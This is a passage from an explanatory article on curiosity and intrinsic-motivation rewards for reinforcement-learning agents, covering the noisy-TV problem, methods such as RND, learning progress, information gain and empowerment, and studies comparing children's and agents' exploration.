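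The researchers checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. The more examples of that other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new ones.

RND also solves the problem with lever C. The agent sees only two outcomes, a lit lamp and a dark one, so the predictor soon learns the target network's output for both. The reward then fades, even though the agent still can't predict which outcome will come next.

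Burda and colleagues compared RND with a reward for errors in predicting the next observation, keeping the rest of the agent the same. They used six Atari games in which points are hard to find. The table gives average final scores for three of them.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity reward | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Reward for error in predicting the next observation | 400 | 33 | 1,712 |
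| RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player explores a building full of traps and locked doors, agents rewarded for surprise did worse than agents with no curiosity reward. The researchers saw the trained agent going back and forth between two rooms. They had set the game to sometimes repeat the previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, so an agent standing at a doorway couldn't tell whether its next step would take it through. Because the screen shows one room at a time, that small uncertainty produced a very large prediction error, and the doorway worked like a noisy TV even though no one had put a TV in the game.

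The curiosity rewards made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and none of the three agents scored above zero in *Pitfall!*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, once an RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing near dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a rolling skull, moving between laser gates and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations are hard to get into, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a reward. In a video game, the agent loses at most a life, but a robot with the same reward might return to the edge of a staircase because it had spent so little time there.

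### Noise in the scene and noise the agent triggers

Hou and colleagues distinguish state noise, which is present without the agent causing it, from action-triggered noise, which the agent's actions cause. White noise covering part of an image and leaves moving in a breeze are both state noise. The television in Burda and colleagues' maze produced action-triggered noise, because the channel changed when the agent chose to change it.

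Noise that the agent triggers itself is harder to deal with for two reasons. First, an agent can walk away from a noisy wall, but it may be able to take a noise-producing action anywhere. Second, Pathak and colleagues' encoder is trained to keep whatever helps identify the agent's last action, and a screen that has just changed channel is strong evidence that the agent pressed the button. Training therefore favors representing the screen, and the resulting features may include its noise.

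Hou and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a car on a hilly track. They added a control that froze the car in place and replaced its observations with random numbers. They then divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited over five runs. With Pathak and colleagues' features, coverage fell from 91% without the added control to 13% with it. With RND, coverage fell less, from 46% to 28%, but RND had explored only about half as much without the control.

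RND does worse here because it removes noise from the prediction target but not from the input. The target network gives a fixed output for each observation, but if every observation is a fresh set of random numbers, the predictor keeps receiving inputs it has never seen.

### Novelty, and the opposite failure

RND rewards novelty, which is different from surprise. A new corridor that looks exactly as the agent expected is novel but not surprising, while the result of a coin toss is still surprising the thousandth time. When there are few possible situations, an agent can measure novelty by counting how often it has met each one. A common novelty reward is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen the situation, including this one.

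An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can fail in the opposite way. It does best by finding a place where nothing happens and staying there. This is often called the dark-room problem, because a dark, silent room is easy to predict. In the box, such an agent would keep pushing lever A, or push nothing.

The table compares the three rewards at the thousandth trial of the same kind. It assumes the world model has learned all it can and a screen shows pictures chosen at random from a million.

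| Reward for | Lever A, or B in one direction | Lever C | Screen of random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise (−log₂ p) | 0 | 1 | 19.9 |
| Novelty (1/√n) | 0.03 | about 0.04 | nearly always 1 |
| Avoiding surprise (log₂ p) | 0 | −1 | −19.9 |

The agent that seeks surprise chooses the screen over lever C, and lever C over the other levers. The agent that seeks novelty soon stops pushing all three levers but, like the first agent, keeps watching the screen. The agent that avoids surprise stays away from both sources of noise, the screen and lever C, and after it first pushes B it has no reason to try anything else.

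A theory in which the brain aims to minimise surprise can avoid this last failure. In the free-energy principle, as Oudeyer describes it, the brain minimises the surprise it expects in future. That includes reducing its uncertainty about the world, which can lead it to explore. An agent with this aim might accept a surprise from lever B today to predict B better tomorrow.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) measured how strongly noise attracts an agent that seeks novelty. The maze had four rooms, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one of the other rooms, an extra number in the agent's observation changed at random at every step. One agent received a task reward for reaching the goal and an RND bonus for novelty. The other received no reward. It was given a goal state and learned a representation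 of the maze that drew it towards places resembling the goal, until it had visited them and found that the goal was not there.

The agent with the novelty bonus spent two to four times as large a share of its time in the noisy room as the other agent did, both before and after it found the goal. The researchers divided the maze, including the values of the random number, into small cells. After 300,000 steps, the agent with the novelty bonus had visited 91% of the cells and the other agent 36%. Without the noise, the figures were 82% and 90%.

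The effect on the task was much smaller. Without noise, the agent with the bonus reached the goal 90% of the time and the other agent 98%. Noise lowered these rates by about 11% and 8%, respectively. The agents also learn by different algorithms, so the bonus may not account for the whole gap in time spent. A cleaner test would run the first agent with and without its bonus. Still, the agent with the bonus kept returning to a room it had no reason to visit, even after it had learned where the goal was.

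### Curiosity bonuses for language models

The experiments described so far used games, mazes and simple simulated machines. A curiosity bonus could similarly attract a language model to meaningless text, and the mathematics shows when to expect this.

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a designer rewards it for surprising text, scoring each token by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The expected reward is then the entropy of the model's own output. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, so the model would maximise its reward by choosing tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random text would earn 15.6 bits per token indefinitely. This is a pure case of triggered noise, because the agent itself produces the randomness.

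Adding a task reward helps only if the bonus is small. Suppose the model maximises its expected task reward plus β times its entropy, now measured with natural logarithms. The best policy gives each possible answer a probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's task reward. If one answer earns 1 and a million others earn 0, the model gives the right answer 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05, but only about 2% of the time with β = 0.1.

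Longer answers make this worse, because the number of possible strings grows quickly with length. If answers are 20 tokens long and only one is right, β must be below about 0.005 for the model to give the right answer more than half the time. Real tasks are less strict, since many wordings of an answer may be correct. Training also starts from a model that already writes fluent text, and may stop long before it reaches this optimum. The calculation therefore describes the behavior the reward favors, and the trained model may behave differently.

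A designer could avoid this trap by rewarding surprise at the results of the model's actions instead of at its own words. For example, a model that writes programs could earn a bonus whenever it wrongly predicted what a program would print. The bonus would encourage it to test code it did not understand. But it could also write a one-line program that prints random numbers, run it again and again, and earn the bonus every time.

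## Rewarding learning instead of surprise

A language model would soon stop getting a bonus for running a program that prints random numbers if the bonus depended on what the model learned from the output. Researchers mainly measure what an agent learns by how much its predictions improve or how much its beliefs change.

### Learning progress and information gain

*Learning progress* is how much the world model's prediction error falls over a period of learning. In the box with three levers, the first push of lever B can reduce the squared error from 0.25 to zero, which is 0.25 of progress. With lever C, progress stops once the only remaining error comes from noise.

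*Information gain* is how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. Hou and colleagues define it as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the beliefs after the observation and those before it. For hypotheses h and an observation e, that is

IG = Σ P(h | e) · log₂( P(h | e) / P(h) )

Before acting, an agent can calculate its expected information gain by averaging the gain over the possible observations. This average equals the expected fall in entropy, which Cook and colleagues used to score children's tests of beads.

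By this measure, lever B pays 1 bit on its first push and nothing afterwards.

Lever C takes longer, because the agent has to find out that the lamp is random. Suppose it starts by assigning probability 1/2 to a coin flip and 1/4 to each of two fixed rules, "lights when pushed up" and "lights when pushed down". The first upward push rules out one of the rules. The coin flip and the remaining rule are then equally likely, so the entropy of its beliefs has fallen from 1.5 bits to 1.

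| Upward pushes so far | Probability of a coin flip | Expected gain from the next upward push |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.5 bits |
| One | 1/2 | 0.31 bits |
| Two with the same result | 1/3 | 0.32 bits |
| Three with the same result | 1/5 | 0.27 bits |
| Any two with different results | 1 | 0 |

Two different results rule out both rules. If the lamp is truly random, the first result that differs from the earlier ones comes, on average, at the third push. The agent then has nothing left to learn from the lever and stops pushing it. The entropy of its beliefs has fallen by 1.5 bits in all, whereas a reward for surprise would total 1,000 bits over a thousand pushes.

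Learning progress gives lever C a different score. The agent's first forecast is 0.5, which is correct. After one lit lamp, it forecasts 0.75 for another upward push, and its expected error rises from 0.25 to 0.31. After a conflicting result, the forecast returns to 0.5. The agent now knows that the lamp is random, but its predictions are no better than when it started, so its learning progress over the whole period is zero.

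To calculate information gain, an agent needs a list of hypotheses with a probability for each. It can then compare experiments before running any of them. The agent can calculate learning progress from just a log of its past errors. But learning progress measures only learning that has already happened, so the agent has to assume that it will keep improving at activities where it has recently improved.

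### An ideal knowledge-seeker

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined an agent whose only goal is information gain. It starts with a set of hypotheses about how its environment works, and gives each hypothesis ν a weight w_ν, the probability that ν is true. Its forecast ξ is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others by Bayes' rule. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on such agents, derives the gain that the agent expects from an action:

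expected gain = Σ w_ν · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here KL(ν ‖ ξ) measures how far one hypothesis's forecast is from the average forecast. For the first upward push of lever C, the average forecast is 1/2. The coin-flip hypothesis gives the same forecast, so it contributes nothing. Each fixed rule predicts the outcome with certainty, which puts it 1 bit away from the average, and each has a weight of 1/4. The weighted sum is 0.5 bits, as in the table. Once the coin-flip hypothesis has all the weight, its forecast is the average forecast, and the expected gain is zero however random the lamp is.

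*AIXIjs* contrasts this agent with two earlier designs that seek observations to which ξ gives a low probability. One is rewarded for surprise, defined as −log ξ(e). Both designs work in a deterministic world, because an agent there can be unsure of an outcome only if it is unsure which hypothesis is true. But in a random world, a rich enough source of noise can keep them observing it forever. *Hooked on Noise*, a demonstration in a small simulated grid, includes one tile that produces random observations. The two surprise-seekers stay with that tile and fail to explore, while the information-seeker ignores it.

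Orseau and colleagues also proved that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions leading into traps it could never leave. It probably avoids these traps because it would have little left to learn in them. Avoiding them does not protect anything else in the environment.

Nobody can build this agent in its most general form. Its hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could simulate, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that does so. No algorithm can calculate K in general. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that a program could reach a nearly optimal version of the agent's policy through a series of guesses that eventually settle, but in general there is no way to tell when they have settled. With so many hypotheses, the agent also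 can't expect to become certain. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before then can rule out.

The agent also has no task. An algorithm called BayesExp adds one by switching between two policies. It normally pursues the task reward, but it seeks information for a while when the amount it could expect to gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. These periods of exploration help because an agent that only seeks reward can decide too early that its current policy is good enough.

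### A robot on a play mat

Learning progress is much easier to compute, and engineers were already using it as a reward on a physical robot in the 2000s. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, wanted a robot to move from easy activities to harder ones without an engineer arranging the order. They had practical reasons not to reward surprise. A robot rewarded for large prediction errors might discover that running fast into a wall makes it bounce unpredictably, and keep doing it.

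Comparing recent errors with earlier ones does not reliably measure learning when a robot has several activities. Suppose its average error is 0.8 when it tries to grip things and 0.1 when it watches a moving light. If it switches from gripping to watching, its error falls by 0.7 although it has learned nothing. A robot rewarded for that fall would keep switching between activities and practise none of them.

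Oudeyer and colleagues' algorithm therefore compares errors only within one kind of situation. It stores every experience, at first in a single region. When a region holds too many experiences, the algorithm splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and list of errors. The algorithm averages these errors over about 25 trials and compares the current average with the one from about 15 trials earlier. The robot usually chooses the action whose region shows the largest recent fall in error, but sometimes acts at random.

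They first tried this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could control a toy by emitting sounds. One range of frequencies made the toy jump to the robot, which was easy to predict. Another stopped the toy where it was, so that the distance to it depended on how the robot moved. A third made the toy move at random. The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the easy sounds, and later on those that stopped the toy. It consistently avoided the random ones. Across 100 runs, it learned the harder relationship about 2.6 times as fast as a robot choosing actions at random. In a typical run, though, the random robot was ahead for roughly the first 3,000 actions, because the curious one was still concentrating on the easy sounds.

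The playground experiment placed a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or hit. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg, and crouch and bite, and five numbers set the details of each action. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. The robot had no built-in information that biting produces a result only when there is something to bite.

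In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, nobody rewarded any of the robot's actions. The robot first acted at random, then spent a period just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, and later it hit in all directions. It then studied how one object entered and left its view, bit the toy that it could bite, and finally hit the one that swung.

Each run took nearly a day, so the researchers built a simulation from several thousand of the robot's recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and of successful hitting in 78% of them. The full sequence, from looking to undirected actions to well-aimed ones, appeared in 34%. To make learning feasible, the researchers had arranged for every object to come back to rest before the next action, so the robot never had to deal with lasting effects of its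 actions.

### Disagreement and estimated noise

A neural network that predicts camera images has no short list of hypotheses, and its inputs are hard to divide into regions. In 2019, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta introduced a substitute for information gain that rewards disagreement between several world models. Hou and colleagues describe the reward as the variance of the models' predictions.

Suppose three untrained models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for lamp C. The variance is 0.06, so the agent gets some reward for pushing the lever. After many pushes, all three models predict 0.5, and the variance and reward fall to zero even though each model still has an expected squared error of 0.25. With lever B, the models come to agree on the right answer. This works because models with different starting points tend to disagree where they have little data and agree where they have plenty. The drawback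 is that the agent has to train and run several models instead of one.

Another approach keeps a single model and subtracts the expected noise from the reward. In a 2022 method by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the network predicts both the next observation and how much that observation will vary. The reward is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. For lamp C, a trained network would predict a variance of 0.25, which cancels the average error. Early in training, however, its variance estimate is unreliable, so a random source can still earn a reward.

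### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues' own method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), also uses two networks. A world model f predicts the next observation, and an error model g predicts how wrong the previous version of the world model would have been. The agent works as follows:

1. In a situation o, it takes an action a and observes the result, o′.
2. It calculates the logarithm of the world model's mean squared error and stores it in a short queue of recent errors.
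3. The error model estimates, from o and a alone, what that logarithm would have been before the world model's last update.
4. The agent receives the estimated old error minus the actual new one as its curiosity reward.
5. After a fixed number of steps, both networks train on the stored data.

The reward is therefore

r = g(o, a) − log MSE(o′, f(o, a))

If the squared error in this situation has fallen from about 0.2 to 0.05, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. For a random lamp the old and new errors are the same on average, so the reward is close to zero even though single pushes vary. Because of the logarithms, the reward depends only on the ratio of the errors. Halving an error of 0.0002 gives the same reward as halving one of 0.2, so the agent can get reward by refining predictions that are already nearly perfect.

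A theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, this reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant, and that each is zero when the other is. Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem does not prove this, because a lower bound does not ensure that the action with the larger reward teaches the agent more. For example, with the constant set to 1, one action could earn a reward of 1.0 and yield 0.1 units of information, while another earned 0.5 and yielded 0.5.

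The theorem's assumptions also fit the problem poorly. It assumes that noise follows a bell curve and is equally strong everywhere, but a noisy TV is noisier than its surroundings. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is hard to extend beyond this kind of noise and rely on experiments for other kinds. The theorem also averages the old error over everything the agent might have believed about the model's parameters, while the error model averages the recorded errors of one earlier model.

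The simplest experiment used images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps, and until then it gave a higher reward for the random transition. A third method, which rewards situations that are far in time from those the agent remembers, never stopped giving a higher reward for the random transition.

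In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM visited the most places in two tests with noise. It reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it stood idle. Without noise, the method based on distance in time visited the most places, with 1,276.

The table gives every method's average coverage in the mountain-car test, where one action froze the car and returned random numbers.

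| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Novelty by distance in time | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation (RND) | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Novelty by a learned measure of distance | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
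| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but four other methods covered more than LPM when there was no noise. In the noisy version, LPM beat disagreement between models by 6 percentage points, but its own results varied by about 15 points either way. Disagreement might therefore be just as good a choice for an engineer with the resources to run it, and a better one where noise is rare.

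Hou and colleagues also tried Atari games in which idle actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. In *Space Invaders*, noise lowered LPM's score by 3.9%, while the score of the method that had done best without noise fell to zero. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, and RND needed at least twice as many. In a maze with deadly lava, LPM did only about as well as Pathak and colleagues' older reward for surprise. Both beat the other methods, so resistance to noise brought no clear advantage where the danger came from exploring too freely.

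### A grid that is half noise

*Curiosity-Critic* derives its reward from a different starting point. Suppose an agent earned, at every update, the total fall in error over everything it had ever observed. When these falls are added up over the whole of training, with no discounting, most of the terms cancel. Each visit then contributes the model's error at the time minus the error that the finished model will have in the same situation:

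r = e_now − e_final

The final error is unknown in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it from the error that remains just after each update. If the critic always output zero, the reward would equal surprise. If the agent used the remaining error instead of the critic's estimate, the reward would equal learning progress over a single update.

The researchers tested this on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half had a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The world model had to predict the pattern from the cell's position. The table gives the model's average error on the left half after 35,000 steps, over five runs, and the share of time the agent spent there late in training.

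| Reward | Final error, learnable half | Late time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND, given the pattern | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Novelty (1/√n) | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Learning progress over one update | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None, random actions | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic, as a table of averages for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic, as a network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
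| Critic told the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Rewarding learning progress over one update did worse than choosing actions at random, and lever C shows how that can happen. Suppose the model predicts 0.5, the lamp lights, and training moves the prediction to 0.6. The error on that push falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which counts as progress even though the model has only shifted towards the result of a coin flip it has just seen. The next push can be rewarded in the same way. Oudeyer and colleagues warned in 2007 that comparing a model just before and just after one experience is sensitive to chance. LPM avoids this problem because it measures both the old and the new error on observations that the model has not yet trained on.

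The critic network did best among the methods without inside knowledge, but keeping the agent in the learnable half can't be the only reason. Compared with the random agent, the novelty-seeker spent more time there but ended with more than twice the error, while the table-based critic spent less time there and did better. Which cells an agent visits, and in what order, must also matter.

### How far the problem is solved

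Information gain solves the noisy-TV problem for an agent with a manageable list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Larger agents have to approximate information gain. Hou and colleagues note that the usual approximations, which keep a probability distribution over the model's parameters, take a lot of computation and are hard to apply to images. LPM and the critic need only one extra network, so computation is no longer the main obstacle.

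Separating noise from ignorance quickly is harder. The agent with lever C could do it in about three pushes because it had only three hypotheses. If it also considered hidden timers and long repeating patterns, it could conclude much less from two conflicting results. A neural network has the same difficulty, even though it has no explicit list of hypotheses. In the grid experiment, the critic's noise estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true level by step 400. But its noise estimate for the learnable cells also rose over roughly the first 500 steps, because the world model was still bad at predicting those cells and the critic counted part of that error as noise.

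Overestimating noise may be harder to correct than underestimating it. When the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the reward stays high, so the agent returns and the critic gets more data. When it overestimates the noise in a learnable cell, the reward falls to zero and the agent returns only by chance. Rewarding learning progress has a similar weakness. Suppose a lamp follows a pattern that repeats every fifty pushes, and the model doesn't improve until it has seen the pattern several times. An agent that follows learning progress may leave before then, whereas one that seeks surprise would stay. An agent designed to avoid noise can therefore miss some difficult things it could have learned.

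The evidence also comes from simple environments. The grid has 900 cells, the maze has three rooms, and the mountain car's state is only a position and a speed. The Atari games are richer, but the researchers added the noise, using random photographs unrelated to the game. Noise in a real building, such as people walking past or a flickering light, is partly predictable and varies from place to place. Each method's inventors also ran its main tests. The grid experiment did not include disagreement or LPM, so these results don't establish whether the critic would beat either of them. Together, the experiments show that an agent can escape an obvious source of pure noise with moderate drawbacks, which the agents of 2018 often failed to do, but they provide little evidence about subtler noise.

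### Whether something is worth learning

Even if that problem were solved perfectly, all these rewards would still measure only whether the agent can learn something, not whether it is worth learning. Imagine a warehouse with a million copies of lever B, each wired at random to work either up or down. Without noise, the first push of each lever gives the agent exactly 1 bit of information. An agent that seeks information could push all million levers just to record which way each one works. If one of the levers also shut a valve that people depended on, the agent would receive the same 1-bit reward for pushing it.

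The tests also don't measure whether what the agent learns is useful. Each cell in the learnable half of the grid shows a shifted version of the same random pattern, and knowing these patterns is of no use outside the grid. The experiment still counts learning them as success, which is reasonable in a test of resistance to noise.

Sometimes an agent learns useful things anyway. The robot that Oudeyer describes got from the joystick to the ball because the objects formed a chain in which each skill led to the next. If the table had been full of learnable toys unconnected to the ball, learning progress could have kept the robot busy with them for much longer.

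According to *AIXIjs*, an advantage of knowledge-seeking agents is that they do not depend on an arbitrary reward, since knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen the hypotheses and their starting weights. But without a designer's reward, the agent also has no information about what the designer cares about. A designer who wants it to learn about the valve before the other levers has to build in that preference another way, such as through the task reward or by limiting which levers the agent can reach.

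## Control over outcomes, and children compared directly with agents

Rewards for learning give as much credit for useless facts as for useful ones, so some researchers have tried rewarding control. An agent that can reliably bring about many different outcomes is well prepared for whatever task comes next, so rewarding control should draw it towards knowledge it can use. The usual measure of control is empowerment, which Daniel Polani and colleagues introduced in 2005. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Polani's group wanted to specify how intelligence might emerge even in very simple organisms.

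### Measuring control

*Empowerment* is the most information an agent's choice of action can carry about what happens next. In a state s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the action, S′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all the ways the agent could divide its choices among its actions. I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state:

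I = Σ p(a) · p(s′ | a) · log₂( p(s′ | a) / p(s′) )

Suppose the agent is at one of the box's levers and can push that lever up or down. At levers A and C, the direction doesn't affect the lamp's chance of lighting, so empowerment is 0 bits. At lever B, the direction determines whether the lamp lights. If the agent picks each direction half the time, its choice carries 1 bit of information about the lamp. This is the maximum, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If it always pushed up, its choices would carry no information, but its empowerment would still be 1 bit because empowerment measures what the agent could do. Some researchers instead measure the information in the agent's actual choices and call it effective empowerment.

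Empowerment is high only when control is both reliable and varied. If a loose wire reversed lamp B one time in ten, empowerment would fall to 0.53 bits. A dial with eight settings, each giving a different brightness, would provide 3 bits. A dial that set the brightness at random would provide none.

The table compares empowerment with surprise and information gain over a thousand pushes of each lever. The agent already knows how levers A and C behave and that lever B works in only one direction.

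| Reward for | Lever A | Lever B | Lever C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | about 1,000 | 0 |

Noise does not attract an agent that seeks empowerment. But the agent stays at lever B, because it keeps earning 1 bit per step long after it has learned everything there. It doesn't need to push the lever to earn this. The eight-setting dial could draw the agent away, but it would then stay at the dial.

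The agent also has to estimate its empowerment from its world model. Before it has touched lever B, the model gives the lamp an even chance of lighting whichever way the lever is pushed, so the estimate is 0 bits, the same as for C. One push raises the estimate for B to 1 bit. An agent that went wherever its current estimate was highest might therefore never try B. To discover the control B offers, the agent would have to count the control it could gain by learning.

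### Causes and control

In *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain*, Gopnik (2024) argues that gaining control and learning causes are parts of one process. Gopnik starts from an interventionist view of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. Someone who finds out that lever B lights the lamp has learned a cause and can now light the lamp at will. Conversely, someone who looks for outcomes that vary with their own actions will find causes.

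Yiu and colleagues, who include Gopnik, add that people can gain empowerment by changing a mental model to fit the world, as a scientist does, or by changing the world to create a new causal link, as an engineer does by building a gas pedal. They also cite evidence that infants enjoy control for its own sake, such as a 1972 study by Watson in which infants smiled and cooed when their actions consistently produced an effect, but not when the effect came regardless of what they did.

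Gopnik's claim that an accurate causal model "necessarily" increases empowerment is too strong. Learning that lamp C is random improves an agent's causal model without giving it any control. Knowing that the moon causes the tides doesn't let anyone control them, although Yiu and colleagues count it as causal knowledge because one can at least imagine moving the moon. Conversely, a person who is given a key gains control over a door without learning anything about locks. Yiu and colleagues concede that existing mathematics does not fully capture the link between causal models and empowerment. Standard causal models treat interventions as coming from outside the model, and reinforcement learning typically has no formal way to build a causal model from actions.

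They present empowerment partly as a remedy for the noisy-TV problem, which they attribute to agents that seek information gain. But an agent that calculates information gain exactly does not have this problem. The advantage of empowerment over information gain is instead that it favours knowledge the agent can act on.

### Three star machines

Yiu and colleagues tested whether people look for control by showing 80 children aged five to ten, and 120 adults, three imaginary machines on a screen. A narrator dropped stars into a large, medium or small slot on each machine, and another star came out. The machines resemble the three levers:

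- One always produced a star of the same size, whichever slot the narrator used (0 bits of empowerment).
- One produced a large, medium or small star to match the slot (1.58 bits).
- One produced stars of random sizes (0 bits).

Participants saw 27 stars come out, and all of them stayed on the screen. The researchers then asked them to make new things, such as an extra-small star, using a new extra-small slot on each machine. Other tasks applied the pattern to hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness. At the end, participants chose a machine to keep, first for work and then for play.

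| | Children | Adults | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the extra-small star correctly | 46% | 81% | 33% |
| Made a dim light bulb correctly | 48% | 69% | 17% |
| Kept the matching machine to make new things | 49% | 75% | 33% |
| Kept the matching machine to play with | 31% | 59% | 33% |

The random machine could also have produced an extra-small star, but only 20% of children and 5% of adults tried it. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine let participants control one feature and varied another at random. Participants dropped in 18 stars themselves. When asked for an extra-large star, 46% of the children and 63% of the adults found the right slot among eight. Many participants could therefore ignore variation they did not control.

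These results show that people can recognise and use control, but they are weaker evidence that people seek it for its own sake. Anyone who wants a small hat has a practical reason to choose the machine that reliably makes one. The question about play is a closer test of curiosity, and children answered it by choosing the three machines about equally often. Adults still preferred the matching machine, but both groups chose the random one more often for play than for work. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children's greater interest in the random machine may reflect noise in their answers or a particular sensitivity to information gain.

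### Children in an agent's maze

Results from children and agents are hard to compare when each group gets a different task. *Exploring Exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and colleagues, 2020) proposed putting both in the same three-dimensional mazes, using DeepMind Lab, a simulator designed for training agents. Four- and five-year-olds moved through a maze using a controller with the same four movements an agent would have. They first explored freely, then searched for a "gummy" in a maze with the same layout.

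In preliminary results, the children who explored least saw about 22% of the maze and later took 95 steps on average to find the gummy. Those who explored most saw up to 71% and took 66 steps. Kosoy and colleagues think the children who explored more had a fuller mental map, but those children may also just have been better with the controller. When the researchers blocked the most direct route, the children who had explored more did not reach the gummy in fewer steps, although a better map should have helped them find a detour.

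Depth-first search, the standard algorithm used for comparison, follows one path to a dead end and then returns to the most recent fork with an untried branch. Where the children had to choose a direction, they matched this rule 90% of the time when exploring freely and 96% when looking for the gummy. They always explored freely first, so familiarity with the maze could explain the increase.

Kosoy and colleagues predicted that reinforcement-learning agents would search less systematically, because an agent usually has to come across an interesting area by chance before a curiosity reward draws it back there. They report no results from such agents, so their maze experiments provide no evidence for this prediction.

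### Twenty minutes in Crafter

A later project did train agents in the same world that people explored. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared adults, children and agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, and the preprint of the same title (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up in detail.

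Twenty-four adults and 26 children aged eight to twelve played for up to 20 minutes. They watched a video about the buttons, but nobody gave them a goal or showed them a score. The researchers trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each, with 13 copies of each kind. The first earned a curiosity reward for reaching the edge of familiar territory, the second earned a curiosity reward for the diversity of the states it visited, and the third earned a task reward for staying healthy and unlocking achievements, such as making a pickaxe. A fourth kind acted at random.

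Adults outperformed both curious agents on every measure of exploration, including the share of the map they covered and the number of achievements they unlocked. The agent with the task reward unlocked about as many achievements per game as adults did. Agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. However, 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before.

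The researchers also scored everyone on three quantities. *Entropy* measured how diverse the states a player visited were, *information gain* measured how new the player's actions were, and *empowerment* measured how well those actions determined what came next. In the published version, all three correlated with exploration progress in both children and adults, although in children the correlation was weaker for information gain than for the other two. In the preprint, information gain had no significant correlation with exploration progress in either group.

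The weaker link may be weak evidence about information gain. In the preprint, the researchers approximated information gain by the growth of log(1 + N), where N is the number of times a player has tried an action in a given state. The first try adds 0.69 to the score, the second 0.41 and the hundredth 0.01, whatever the player learns. This measure is closer to novelty than to information gain in the sense of a change in beliefs. Lidayan and colleagues point out that players can raise the score by trying many actions that have no effect.

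The preprint also reports a preliminary finding about ten children who talked to themselves enough for analysis. Those whose remarks more often stated a goal unlocked more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). The researchers want to confirm this with a larger sample.

### Why the scores do not reveal motives

People's empowerment scores don't establish that they explore in order to gain control. The researchers knew what each agent was rewarded for, and inferring those rewards from the agents' scores would have given the wrong answer for two of them. The agent rewarded for novelty ended with more empowerment than the children, although it was not rewarded for control. The agent rewarded for visiting diverse states had lower entropy than the other trained agents.

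Some of the correlation may also come from how the researchers defined the measures. The preprint included the player's inventory in the state, so a player who made a new tool both unlocked an achievement and entered a new state. Total empowerment was a sum over states, so it tended to grow as a player reached more states.

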